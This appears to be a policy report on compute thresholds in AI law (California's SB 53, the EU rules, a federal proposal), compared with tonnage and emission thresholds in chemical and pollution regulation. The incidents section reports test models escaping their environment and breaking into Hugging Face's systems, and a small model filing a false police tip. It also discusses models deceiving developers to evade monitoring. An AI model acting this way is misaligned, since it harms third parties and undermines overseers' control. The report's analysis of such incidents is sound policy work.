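Nie and colleagues do not report that any of this harmed users, and the later versions also followed a character's instructions better. But if long, absorbing conversations are dangerous for a vulnerable teenager, a developer can make them longer and more absorbing with post-training that adds very little to total compute.

### Biological design tools

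Specialised biological models have far fewer users, but a single misuse could be catastrophic. Some design proteins or whole genomes, while others predict how a mutation would change a virus. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, assessed such models in their 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, identified 367 that might have leading capabilities, and chose 57 of those to assess in full (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They considered what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was, and how easily people could get it.

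RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of the 57 tools its highest rating, "Red", and rated another 15 "Amber". The capabilities that earned a Red rating include predicting mutations that could help a pandemic virus evade immunity. More than 60% of the Red tools (at least eight) are open source. The researchers selected the 57 to represent the most advanced tools, so the share of Red ratings among all 1,131 tools is probably much lower.

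Biological AI models use little compute. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* presents a database of 1,196 models. The available estimates of their training compute range from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks data limits progress in this field more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

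Evo 2 would have crossed the threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models in President Biden's executive order, but no current law with a general threshold sets a lower one for such models. The right figure is unclear, since GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute tracks the risk of these tools.

Safeguards are also rare. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of the models in its database, excluding large language models. Evo 2's developers left certain viral sequences out of its training data, but anyone with a model's parameters and the missing data can fine-tune the model on that data to restore the missing ability.

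The index rates potential for misuse, not actual harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI-generated designs are digital predictions that cause no physical harm until someone produces them. Production takes a laboratory, materials and skill, but experts can do it. Zakaria describes researchers who used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made working viruses that killed *E. coli*.

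Zakaria raises the possibility that people with less skill might manage more if a general-purpose model planned the work and operated the tools for them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is about the same combination. A compute threshold applies to each model separately, so it would miss a danger that comes from using two together.

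### Why exposure can outweigh hazard

A weaker model can do more harm than a stronger one if it is easier to misuse. Suppose scams written with a large hosted model succeed twice as often as scams written with a small model on the scammer's own computer, but the large model's provider blocks 90% of attempts to write them. For the same number of attempts, the small model leads to five times as many successful scams.

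Small open models are cheap to run, although hosted models are getting cheaper too. Puri notes that GPT-4.1 costs about a fifteenth as much per token as GPT-4 did in early 2023. More importantly, people can run a small open model offline, where its developer never sees the prompts. OpenAI has closed accounts used for cyberattacks, but a developer cannot cut off someone who has downloaded its model. Users can also disable the filters on their own copy or remove its refusals by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Large open-weight models have the same problems, but fewer people own the hardware to run them.

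Character.AI, by contrast, reached a mass audience through a hosted service, so it could change the rules for everyone. In October 2025 it announced a limit of two hours of conversation a day for users under 18, followed by a full ban from November 25, according to Sacra's *Character AI*. A regulator could have required these restrictions earlier without knowing any model's training compute.

A small system can also affect many people when an institution acts on its output. Tech Policy Press describes how the Dutch tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a simple risk-profiling algorithm that used attributes such as income and dual nationality. The agency wrongly pursued families for debts. Some parents lost custody of their children, and some of the people it accused killed themselves.

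### How much harm small models add

Frontier laws are not meant to prevent most of these harms. Even the Ubiquiti fraud would have had to be more than 20 times as large to reach the $1 billion damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. If legislators extended these laws to cover deepfakes and scams, regulators would have less time for the largest developers, whose models have broken into real companies' systems during tests.

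Other laws already apply to many of these harms, whatever the size of the model. Fraud is a crime with or without AI. The EU requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content and has now banned "nudifier" systems. The UK prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes, and in the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish them without consent. Families can sue a chatbot company, and state attorneys general can enforce consumer protection law against it.

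But these laws mostly apply after the harm is done, and often to people who are hard to find. Hawkins and colleagues note that critics faulted the UK's law for covering the sharing of deepfakes but not their creation. They also found almost 200 deepfake variants on Hugging Face, although the site's rules forbid depicting people without their consent. Lawsuits are less useful against a bankrupt company, which may have little money left to pay the families.

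A stronger objection is that much of this harm would happen anyway. What matters for regulation is the added harm, also called marginal harm:

Added harm = harm with the model − harm without it

People made fake nudes with Photoshop long before image models existed. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit posts came years before ChatGPT, so two of Puri's four simulations show that a small model could take over work that people and simple software were already doing. If a gang that used to make 1,000 scam calls by hand makes 10,000 with a cloned voice, and the same share succeed, the model accounts for nine-tenths of the harm. If the gang still makes only 1,000 calls and uses the model to save effort, the model adds no harm.

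The case that small models add harm is strongest for deepfakes. Faking a photograph by hand takes skill and time for each picture, whereas a finished add-on can produce any number of them. The first Celebrity variant appeared on Civitai in November 2022, and in December 2024 users uploaded almost 2,400. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, which suggests that a better open model increased the supply. Harm probably grew too, though not necessarily as much as uploads.

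The figures for fraud are less informative. Puri cites a report by SlashNext, a security company, that phishing rose by 1,265% between October 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT was released during that period, but other things also changed, and the figure does not separate small open models from large hosted ones. Measuring the harm from companion chatbots would require comparing them with whatever lonely teenagers would otherwise have done, which might have been better or worse for them.

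Researchers can sometimes measure added harm by experiment. RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without access to language models, and found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025) later argued that newer models do increase the risk, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND. A finding of no added harm can therefore go out of date quickly. Both studies concerned general models, so they don't settle how much harm the specialised biological tools add.

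The harm a model adds also depends on what else is available. If dozens of similar models are free to download, one more adds almost nothing, and deleting one of Civitai's 34,439 Celebrity variants would hardly help anyone. But together these models may add a great deal of harm, so a regulator who considered only what each one adds separately could clear them all.

Biological tools are the exception to the claim that frontier laws have other purposes. California's law lists help with a biological weapon among the catastrophes it covers, but the tools with a Red rating almost certainly fall below its compute threshold. Many would be exempt even without the threshold, because a model that handles only proteins is probably not a foundation model under the law's definition. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that if governments look only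 at training compute, safeguards may come too late, after the risks have become apparent.

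## What the existing thresholds have caught and missed

The laws with compute thresholds are too new to have a record on preventing disasters. By December 2026, though, there was enough evidence to compare the models and incidents the laws cover with the ones that worried people. The thresholds have caught the largest developers, as legislators intended, but have missed some very capable models that took less compute than expected. Some serious incidents also fell outside the laws, mostly for reasons unrelated to compute.

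### Counting the models above each threshold

Four models had crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, and Epoch AI counted 24 a year later. Kumar and Manning forecast the count through 2028 from the trend up to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Date | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023, counted | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2024, counted | 24 | 0 | 0 |
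| April 2025, counted | About 30 | 2 | 0 |
| End of 2025, forecast | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| End of 2026, forecast | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| End of 2027, forecast | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

According to these figures, about as many models would be above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 as were above 10²⁵ at the end of 2026.

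To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast the world's total AI compute will grow. They had estimates of 3.4 and 6.3 times a year from two sources and gave the lower one three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same way as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute.

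Kumar and Manning checked the method against past years, but the check is weaker than it looks. Their ranges contain every true count from 2020 to 2023, but they had used those same years to fit the trend. They estimated 23 models for the end of 2024, when the real count was 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest training run to its estimated real value. They also used a database of only notable models, so their medians are probably too low. On the other hand, no single law covers every model in the count. For example, developers offer some of them only in China.

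The European Commission had not changed its threshold by August 2026, when its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable. Bertuzzi had reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update because the threshold reflected the technology of 2023. At that time, tens of models were expected to cross the threshold, consistent with the median forecast of 32 additions in 2026.

Whether the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is out of date depends on its purpose. It is clearly too low to pick out only the few leading models. But if it is meant to catch any model above a certain level of ability, raising it would add to an existing problem, because more efficient training already lets more capable models stay below a fixed threshold each year. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 should be about as good as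 one trained with 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. That is more than four times the compute of the largest model of 2023, so a higher threshold would exempt models more capable than any that existed when legislators chose the current one.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a poor guide to how many are dangerous if developers can reach the frontier with less compute. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some at the frontier. If so, some of the world's most capable models do not count as frontier models under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

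Anthropic could still be covered as a company, because California's law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above 10²⁶. But the law requires transparency reports only for new frontier models, and its incident rules apply only to frontier models. Anthropic has long published safety reports on its models voluntarily, so the public may notice little difference. A rival that reached the same level with every model below 10²⁶ would have no duties under the law.

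EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the frontier much higher. It associates leading frontier models with about 10²⁷ FLOP but gives no source for the figure. The article reports remarks by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration.

Both figures could be right if the largest models from other companies used ten times as much compute as most Claude models, but a difference that large would be surprising between models of similar ability. At a 2.8-fold yearly gain, it is worth about two and a quarter years of progress, a huge lead for one company to have over its closest rivals. Kumar and Manning's forecast allows for up to five models above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026, but it seems more likely that few frontier models use anything like that much compute, or that the two figures count different things. A total for pre-training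 alone can be well below one that includes reinforcement learning, and California's law counts both.

McCandlish is in a good position to know, but he isn't neutral. His statement supports Anthropic's campaign for a lower threshold and is hard for outsiders to check.

California's legislators removed the parts of SB 53 that might have dealt with such models. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they responded to opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. They also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for the stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million. The state now gets yearly advice on whether the definitions still fit, but only a new law can change them.

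### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these events triggered the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, and that the public learned of the Hugging Face case because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The state held that the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

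That "reporting threshold" is not the compute threshold. Developers have to report what the law calls a critical safety incident, and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

| Kind of incident | How the Hugging Face case compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's parameters, and death or injury results | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
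| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | The models escaped control, but with no reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out the deception don't count | Arguable; it depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much added risk the event revealed |

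The third kind comes closest to describing what happened. Legislators had this sort of behaviour in mind, since the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes escape from a developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk. But the third kind also requires that someone be harmed, and no one was, which probably kept the incident out.

The compute threshold could also have excluded the incident if the two models were below 10²⁶. But the incident failed the harm requirement regardless of the models' compute, so lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵, or abolishing it, would have made no difference.

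The reactions to the incident support this reading. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. Both bills used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

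OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked in August for changes that are also unrelated to compute. Constantin reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it would define as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face case, but it would leave out a model that only tampered with its own developer's systems. OpenAI proposes separate security measures against that.

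The gap weakens the main argument for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. For that, the state needs reports of near misses, which are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If developers have to report a loss of control only after someone is hurt, the state learns about the danger too late to use the information. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

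### A small model's false report

The best-known incidents involved leading developers, but at least one involved a small model. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The police system marked the tip as spam.

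Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, inexpensive models, so this one probably took well under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The case shows that a model can act on the outside world in harmful ways without being at frontier scale, but not that small models do so more often than large ones. Suppose a company runs 900,000 automated tasks with its small model and 100,000 with its large one, and each goes wrong once in 100,000 tasks. The small model will cause nine incidents and the large one will cause one, even though they are equally reliable. Cheap models tend to get more of this kind of work, so incident counts are hard to interpret unless we know how many tasks each model ran.

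The list of companies involved counts in favour of compute thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the biggest spenders on training compute, so they are the kind of developer a high threshold is meant to catch. But this is partly a selection effect, because large companies run more tests, watch them more closely and face more pressure to publish what they find. A small developer might never notice that its model had entered someone else's system, and if it did notice, no frontier law would require it to tell anyone.

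### What California's November report would change

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom had commissioned after that summer's incidents. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and that independent bodies test models at every stage of training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

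None of these recommendations would change the compute threshold. The first would make it less important, because a baseline for all companies would apply to a model trained with 10²³ FLOP as well as to one trained with 10²⁷. Wider incident reporting and testing during development could also close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, depending on how legislators define an incident. If the definition still required death or injury, a similar break-in would not be reportable even with testing at more stages.

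Taken literally, "all" includes a three-person company that fine-tunes a small model, and independent testing at every stage would take up a far larger share of that company's budget than of OpenAI's. Legislators would probably need a way to decide which developers must meet the full requirements and which only have to meet a short list of basic rules. They could easily end up using compute again to sort developers, with the same weaknesses as before. Singer and colleagues also treat which companies to cover as a decision California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

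These are still only proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January to put them into effect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think a law could pass early in 2027 and that states are more likely than Congress to act quickly (*Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

### The dispute over 10²⁵

The federal debate is about whether to lower the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the same scope and says the rules should apply to nobody else. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) reports that the rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI,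 Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. He asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On November 30, EconoTimes reports, he added that compliance would cost small developers relatively more than large ones, which could favor the established laboratories.

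This is a fairly strong objection to using a compute threshold alone. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, which many startups could raise. If hardware keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, the price will fall to about $1.8 million by 2028. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much. Kumar and Manning's medians suggest that models above 10²⁵ would outnumber those above 10²⁶ by about three to one at the end of 2026 and about two to one at the end of 2028.

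But Anthropic's June proposal did not rely on compute alone. A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would have no duties under it. If a bill keeps both the compute and financial conditions, small firms would not bear the cost until they had grown large. Sacks did say "eventually", and a successful startup could one day pass $500 million in revenue, but by then it could presumably afford a safety team.

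The other reply to Sacks is that the gap between 10²⁵ and the frontier is smaller than the hundredfold he describes. If McCandlish is right, some frontier models are less than ten times above 10²⁵, and a much higher threshold would exempt them. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold of 10²⁷ would cover about two models worldwide.

However, a lower threshold would soon become inadequate. Suppose a frontier model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2026. At a 2.8-fold yearly gain in training efficiency, another developer could match it with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after a little over two years. In its proposal, Anthropic says it expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

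The size condition protects small firms, but it exempts them however capable their models are. A company with modest revenue could train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, release it for anyone to download and have no obligations to the government. That may be acceptable while only rich companies can reach the frontier, but it becomes less acceptable as training gets cheaper.

Safety advocates criticised the same draft bill from the other side, for reasons that have little to do with compute. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards to meet. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The bill would also override the frontier laws of California,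 New York and Illinois. More models would come under some federal rule, but those above 10²⁶ would lose the state rules that now apply to them. Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws. The effect of such a bill on public safety depends much more on the strength of its duties than on the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

### Efficient models or a peak in the middle

Examined individually, the cases that the thresholds missed in 2026 don't support the conclusion that the most dangerous models are now mid-size.

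| Case | What probably kept it out of California's rules | Would a threshold of 10²⁵ have covered it? | Evidence of a peak in risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Claude models below 10²⁶ | The compute threshold | Probably | No; they are among the most capable models |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | The harm requirement | No | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip | The harm requirement, and probably the compute threshold too | No | No; a single minor case |

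The Claude models are an example of drift. They were trained with less compute than legislators expected a frontier model to use, but they are no less capable. On a plot of risk against capability instead of compute, they would appear near the top, next to models trained with more compute, and risk could still rise steadily with capability.

A peak would mean that mid-size models caused more harm than both smaller and larger ones. To find one, researchers would need to compare models of several sizes that do the same kind of work under the same safeguards, and know how much people use each one. The public record of the 2026 incidents does not allow that comparison because the few known cases come from different companies, tests and tasks.

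The absence of a peak in this record is only weak evidence that none exists, because the laws limit which incidents regulators hear about. California requires incident reports only for models above 10²⁶, so a widely used model at 10²⁴ could cause many more incidents than any frontier model without its developer having to report any of them. The wider reporting that California's November report recommends could fill some of this gap, but only if it covers models below the compute threshold and includes developers' figures on how much people use them.

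## Quantity thresholds in chemical and pollution law

Regulators of chemicals and pollution have used quantity thresholds for decades, though they have long known that quantity is a poor guide to danger. A kilogram of dioxin is far more dangerous than a tonne of table salt. The laws still start with quantity because companies can weigh what they make, but most have extra rules for cases where weight doesn't reflect the danger.

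The tonnage of a chemical is mainly a proxy for exposure, since a substance made in large amounts is likely to reach more people. Training compute is supposed to indicate how capable, and therefore how hazardous, a model is. Tonnage thresholds therefore tend to miss small amounts of very toxic substances. Compute thresholds can miss modest models that millions of people use, as well as efficient or specialised models that are more hazardous than their compute indicates.

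### REACH and its tonnage bands

The EU's main chemicals law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), adopted in 2006. A company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Each higher tonnage band adds to the data the company must supply. The table lists the main additions.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main data added at this level |
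|---|---|
| 1 | Physical and chemical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; short-term toxicity if swallowed; a test for mutations in bacteria; effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 | A 28-day toxicity study; screening for effects on reproduction; further tests for genetic damage; short-term toxicity to fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100 | A 90-day toxicity study; effects on the developing fetus; long-term effects on aquatic life; build-up in living things |
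| 1,000 | A fuller study of reproduction; a fetal study in a second species; long-term effects on soil and sediment life; in some cases a cancer study |

At 100 tonnes and above, companies first submit proposals for the more demanding tests, and ECHA decides whether the tests should go ahead. This helps avoid unnecessary animal experiments. The chemical safety report, which assesses how people can use the substance safely, is required only from 10 tonnes, as the Northern Irish regulator HSENI explains.

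Requirements can be even lighter in the lowest band. According to Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, some substances already on the market when REACH began need only physical and chemical data if they meet neither of two criteria. The first is a prediction that the substance causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or that it persists and accumulates in the environment. The second is that it has widely dispersed uses and is likely to be hazardous to health or the environment. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) still tells registrants to submit all the relevant information they have, including anything their band does not require.

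REACH also used hazard to decide who had to register first. The November 30, 2010 deadline applied to substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes a year or more, according to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance's *What applies after 31.5.2018*. It also applied to substances very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes a year, and to those classified as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm from 1 tonne.

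REACH counts tonnage separately for each company, a weakness in the bands that would also matter for AI. If ten importers each bring in 9 tonnes of a substance, the EU receives 90 tonnes, but each importer must submit only the data for the lowest band. A single importer of 90 tonnes would need the 28-day study and the safety report. If the ten importers brought in 0.9 tonnes each, none would have to register.

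### Controls that ignore tonnage

Two parts of REACH apply to dangerous substances even in small amounts. The first is authorisation. The authorities can identify a substance as one "of very high concern" if it causes cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, if it persists in the environment and accumulates in living things, or if it raises equivalent concern, as some hormone-disrupting chemicals do. If the Commission then adds it to the authorisation list, companies must stop using it after a set date unless they have permission for a particular use. Authorisation has no minimum tonnage, but some uses are exempt, including laboratory research on less than a tonne a year.

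Restriction is broader and lets the Commission ban or limit the manufacture, sale or use of any substance that poses an unacceptable risk, again without a minimum tonnage. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and 6 more in the final stages of evaluation.

Both powers need evidence that a substance is dangerous, and the tonnage bands determine much of what evidence exists. A substance made at 5 tonnes a year may damage organs after weeks of exposure, but its maker does not have to run the 28-day study that could reveal this, so the authorities may have no reason to list it. This is the main criticism of how REACH treats low-tonnage chemicals. The Commission largely accepted it in its 2020 Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, which promised data requirements that would identify all carcinogens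 whatever their volume.

Testing everything fully would be expensive, though. Suppose a full set of tests costs €500,000 and a company sells 2 tonnes a year of a speciality chemical at €50 a kilogram. Its sales are €100,000 a year, so the tests would cost as much as five years' sales. The company would probably withdraw the product, even if it was harmless.

The planned reform of REACH has stalled. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews its proposals, rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen the law. Ranger (2026), in *EU REACH regulation*, quotes her as saying that reopening it "would not be helpful" when industry needed certainty. German chemical companies welcomed the decision. European campaign groups had objected to the industry's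 influence. One of them, Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

The Commission could still require more testing of low-tonnage chemicals. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) explains that the Commission can amend the law's technical annexes, which contain the data requirements for each tonnage band, without the Parliament. The Commission appears to have dropped the idea of a duty to register polymers.

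The same route could let regulators account for mixtures. REACH mostly assesses one substance at a time, but people and wildlife are exposed to many at once. In August 2026 the Commission publicised a proposal by European scientists for a "mixture allocation factor". It uses the "risk cup" idea that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) developed for pesticides. If five chemicals with similar effects each reach 30% of their safe limit, each passes its own assessment, but together they fill the cup to 150% of the acceptable total. Lorusso (2026) explains in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that the method would divide an acceptable total risk among substances according to how much each contributes. EU law does not require this yet.

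### Lower thresholds for the worst chemicals

The US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) varies its reporting threshold. Facilities report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release or otherwise handle as waste, and EPA publishes the figures. A facility must report if it is in a listed industry, has at least 10 full-time employees and exceeds the threshold for a listed chemical. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets the general threshold at 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical that a facility makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways. Regulators phased in the 25,000-pound threshold, starting at 75,000 pounds for 1987 and reaching the final level for 1989.

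For some chemicals the threshold is much lower:

| Chemical | Yearly threshold | Compared with 25,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals, made or processed | 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kg) | The same |
| Lead, with an exception for some alloys | 100 pounds (45 kg) | 250 times lower |
| Listed PFAS | 100 pounds (45 kg) | 250 times lower |
| Mercury; polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) | 10 pounds (4.5 kg) | 2,500 times lower |
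| Dioxins and similar compounds | 0.1 grams | About 113 million times lower |

Most of these chemicals have low thresholds because they are persistent and bioaccumulative as well as toxic. EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals Rules Under the TRI Program* explains that they stay in the environment for a long time and build up in body tissue. Small yearly releases can therefore add up to a harmful dose.

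PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a large family of fluorinated compounds, many of which hardly break down. Congress itself set their threshold at 100 pounds in the defence authorisation act of December 2019. Another gap remained, because facilities could ignore a chemical that made up less than 1% of a mixture, or less than 0.1% if it was a carcinogen. A factory processing a million pounds of a product containing 0.5% of a non-carcinogenic PFAS would handle 5,000 pounds of it, 50 times that amount, but could count none of it towards the threshold. In October 2023 EPA closed this gap by moving the listed PFAS into its group of "chemicals of special concern", to which the exemption does not apply. EPA expected more complete data as a result, since many products contain PFAS at low concentrations.

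Other adjustments in the inventory bring the rules closer to actual exposure. A facility that handles several members of a listed chemical category must add up their quantities before comparing the total with the threshold. For most chemicals, a facility can use a higher threshold of a million pounds if no more than 500 pounds a year end up as releases or other waste, and file a short certification instead of a full report. Chemicals of special concern do not qualify.

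EPA can also require a facility to report even if it does not meet the ordinary criteria, because of a chemical's toxicity, nearby homes or other polluters, or a history of releases. In December 2021 it used this power on 29 plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas. This power is easier to use than REACH's authorisation list because EPA can act on one facility without regulating the substance everywhere. But TRI only requires disclosure, so an unnecessary designation gives a company extra paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban could close its business.

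### Removing an exemption for small volumes

Another US law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, so that the agency can assess the risks. Chemicals made in small amounts are eligible for a shorter review, nominally 30 days. Goldberg Segalla's *EPA Removes Toxic Substances Control Act Exemptions for PFAS* gives the limit for this low-volume exemption as 10,000 kilograms a year.

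This limit was a poor fit for PFAS because it is about 220 times the 100 pounds at which a facility must report PFAS to the TRI. A company could have made an amount that was "low" under one law but far above the reporting threshold in the other. According to AIHA's *EPA Finalizes Process for Reviewing New Chemicals* (2024), some PFAS received exemptions from full review in the past.

In December 2024, EPA issued a final rule that makes all new PFAS ineligible for the low-volume exemption, along with certain other persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals (Federal Register, 2024). The rule also excludes them from a separate exemption for chemicals with low releases and exposure. EPA did not have to lower the 10,000-kilogram limit for other chemicals.

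Indian Chemical News' *ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule* (2024) reports that the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, called the change an unnecessary hurdle for PFAS. The group's complaint about delays was reasonable. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA still regularly misses its 90-day and 30-day deadlines, and that 571 submissions were waiting on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. If a full review takes far longer than the law intends, sending more chemicals to it delays harmless products as well as dangerous ones.

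Quantity could also become more important again. A Senate draft would write modified versions of both exemptions into the statute, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). In November 2025, EPA proposed narrowing a separate PFAS reporting rule, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that the agency asked for comments on adding a production-volume threshold.

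### Small sources of air pollution

The US Clean Air Act deals most directly with harm from many small sources, so it is the closest match to the problem of many small AI models. Section 112 covers nearly 190 hazardous air pollutants. A site is a "major source" if it emits, or could emit, at least 10 US tons (about 9 tonnes) a year of any one of them or 25 tons of any combination. The total includes emissions from all sources on neighbouring land under common control, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a plant into several small ones on paper. The EPA can also set a lower threshold for a pollutant that is unusually potent or persistent.

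Every smaller stationary source is an "area source". A single dry cleaner or petrol station emits little, but a city has hundreds of them, often close to people's homes. In 1990 Congress told EPA to identify at least 30 pollutants from area sources that posed the greatest threat to health in the largest number of urban areas. EPA then had to regulate enough categories of area sources to cover 90% of all area-source emissions of those pollutants.

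Here is an invented example for one pollutant. Twenty factories emit 15 tons each, or 300 tons in total, while 10,000 small businesses emit 1,000 tons between them:

| Source | Emissions a year | Cumulative share of small-source emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 factories (major sources) | 300 tons | Not included |
| Dry cleaners | 500 tons | 50% |
| Metal-cleaning workshops | 300 tons | 80% |
| Printers | 120 tons | 92% |
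| All other small businesses | 80 tons | 100% |

The 10-ton threshold covers only the factories, which account for 23% of all emissions. To reach 90% of the emissions from small sources, the regulator adds the three largest categories of small sources, which brings the total covered to 1,220 of the 1,300 tons, or 94%. The printers' combined emissions determine whether they are covered, so the regulator never has to decide whether a typical printer is dangerous.

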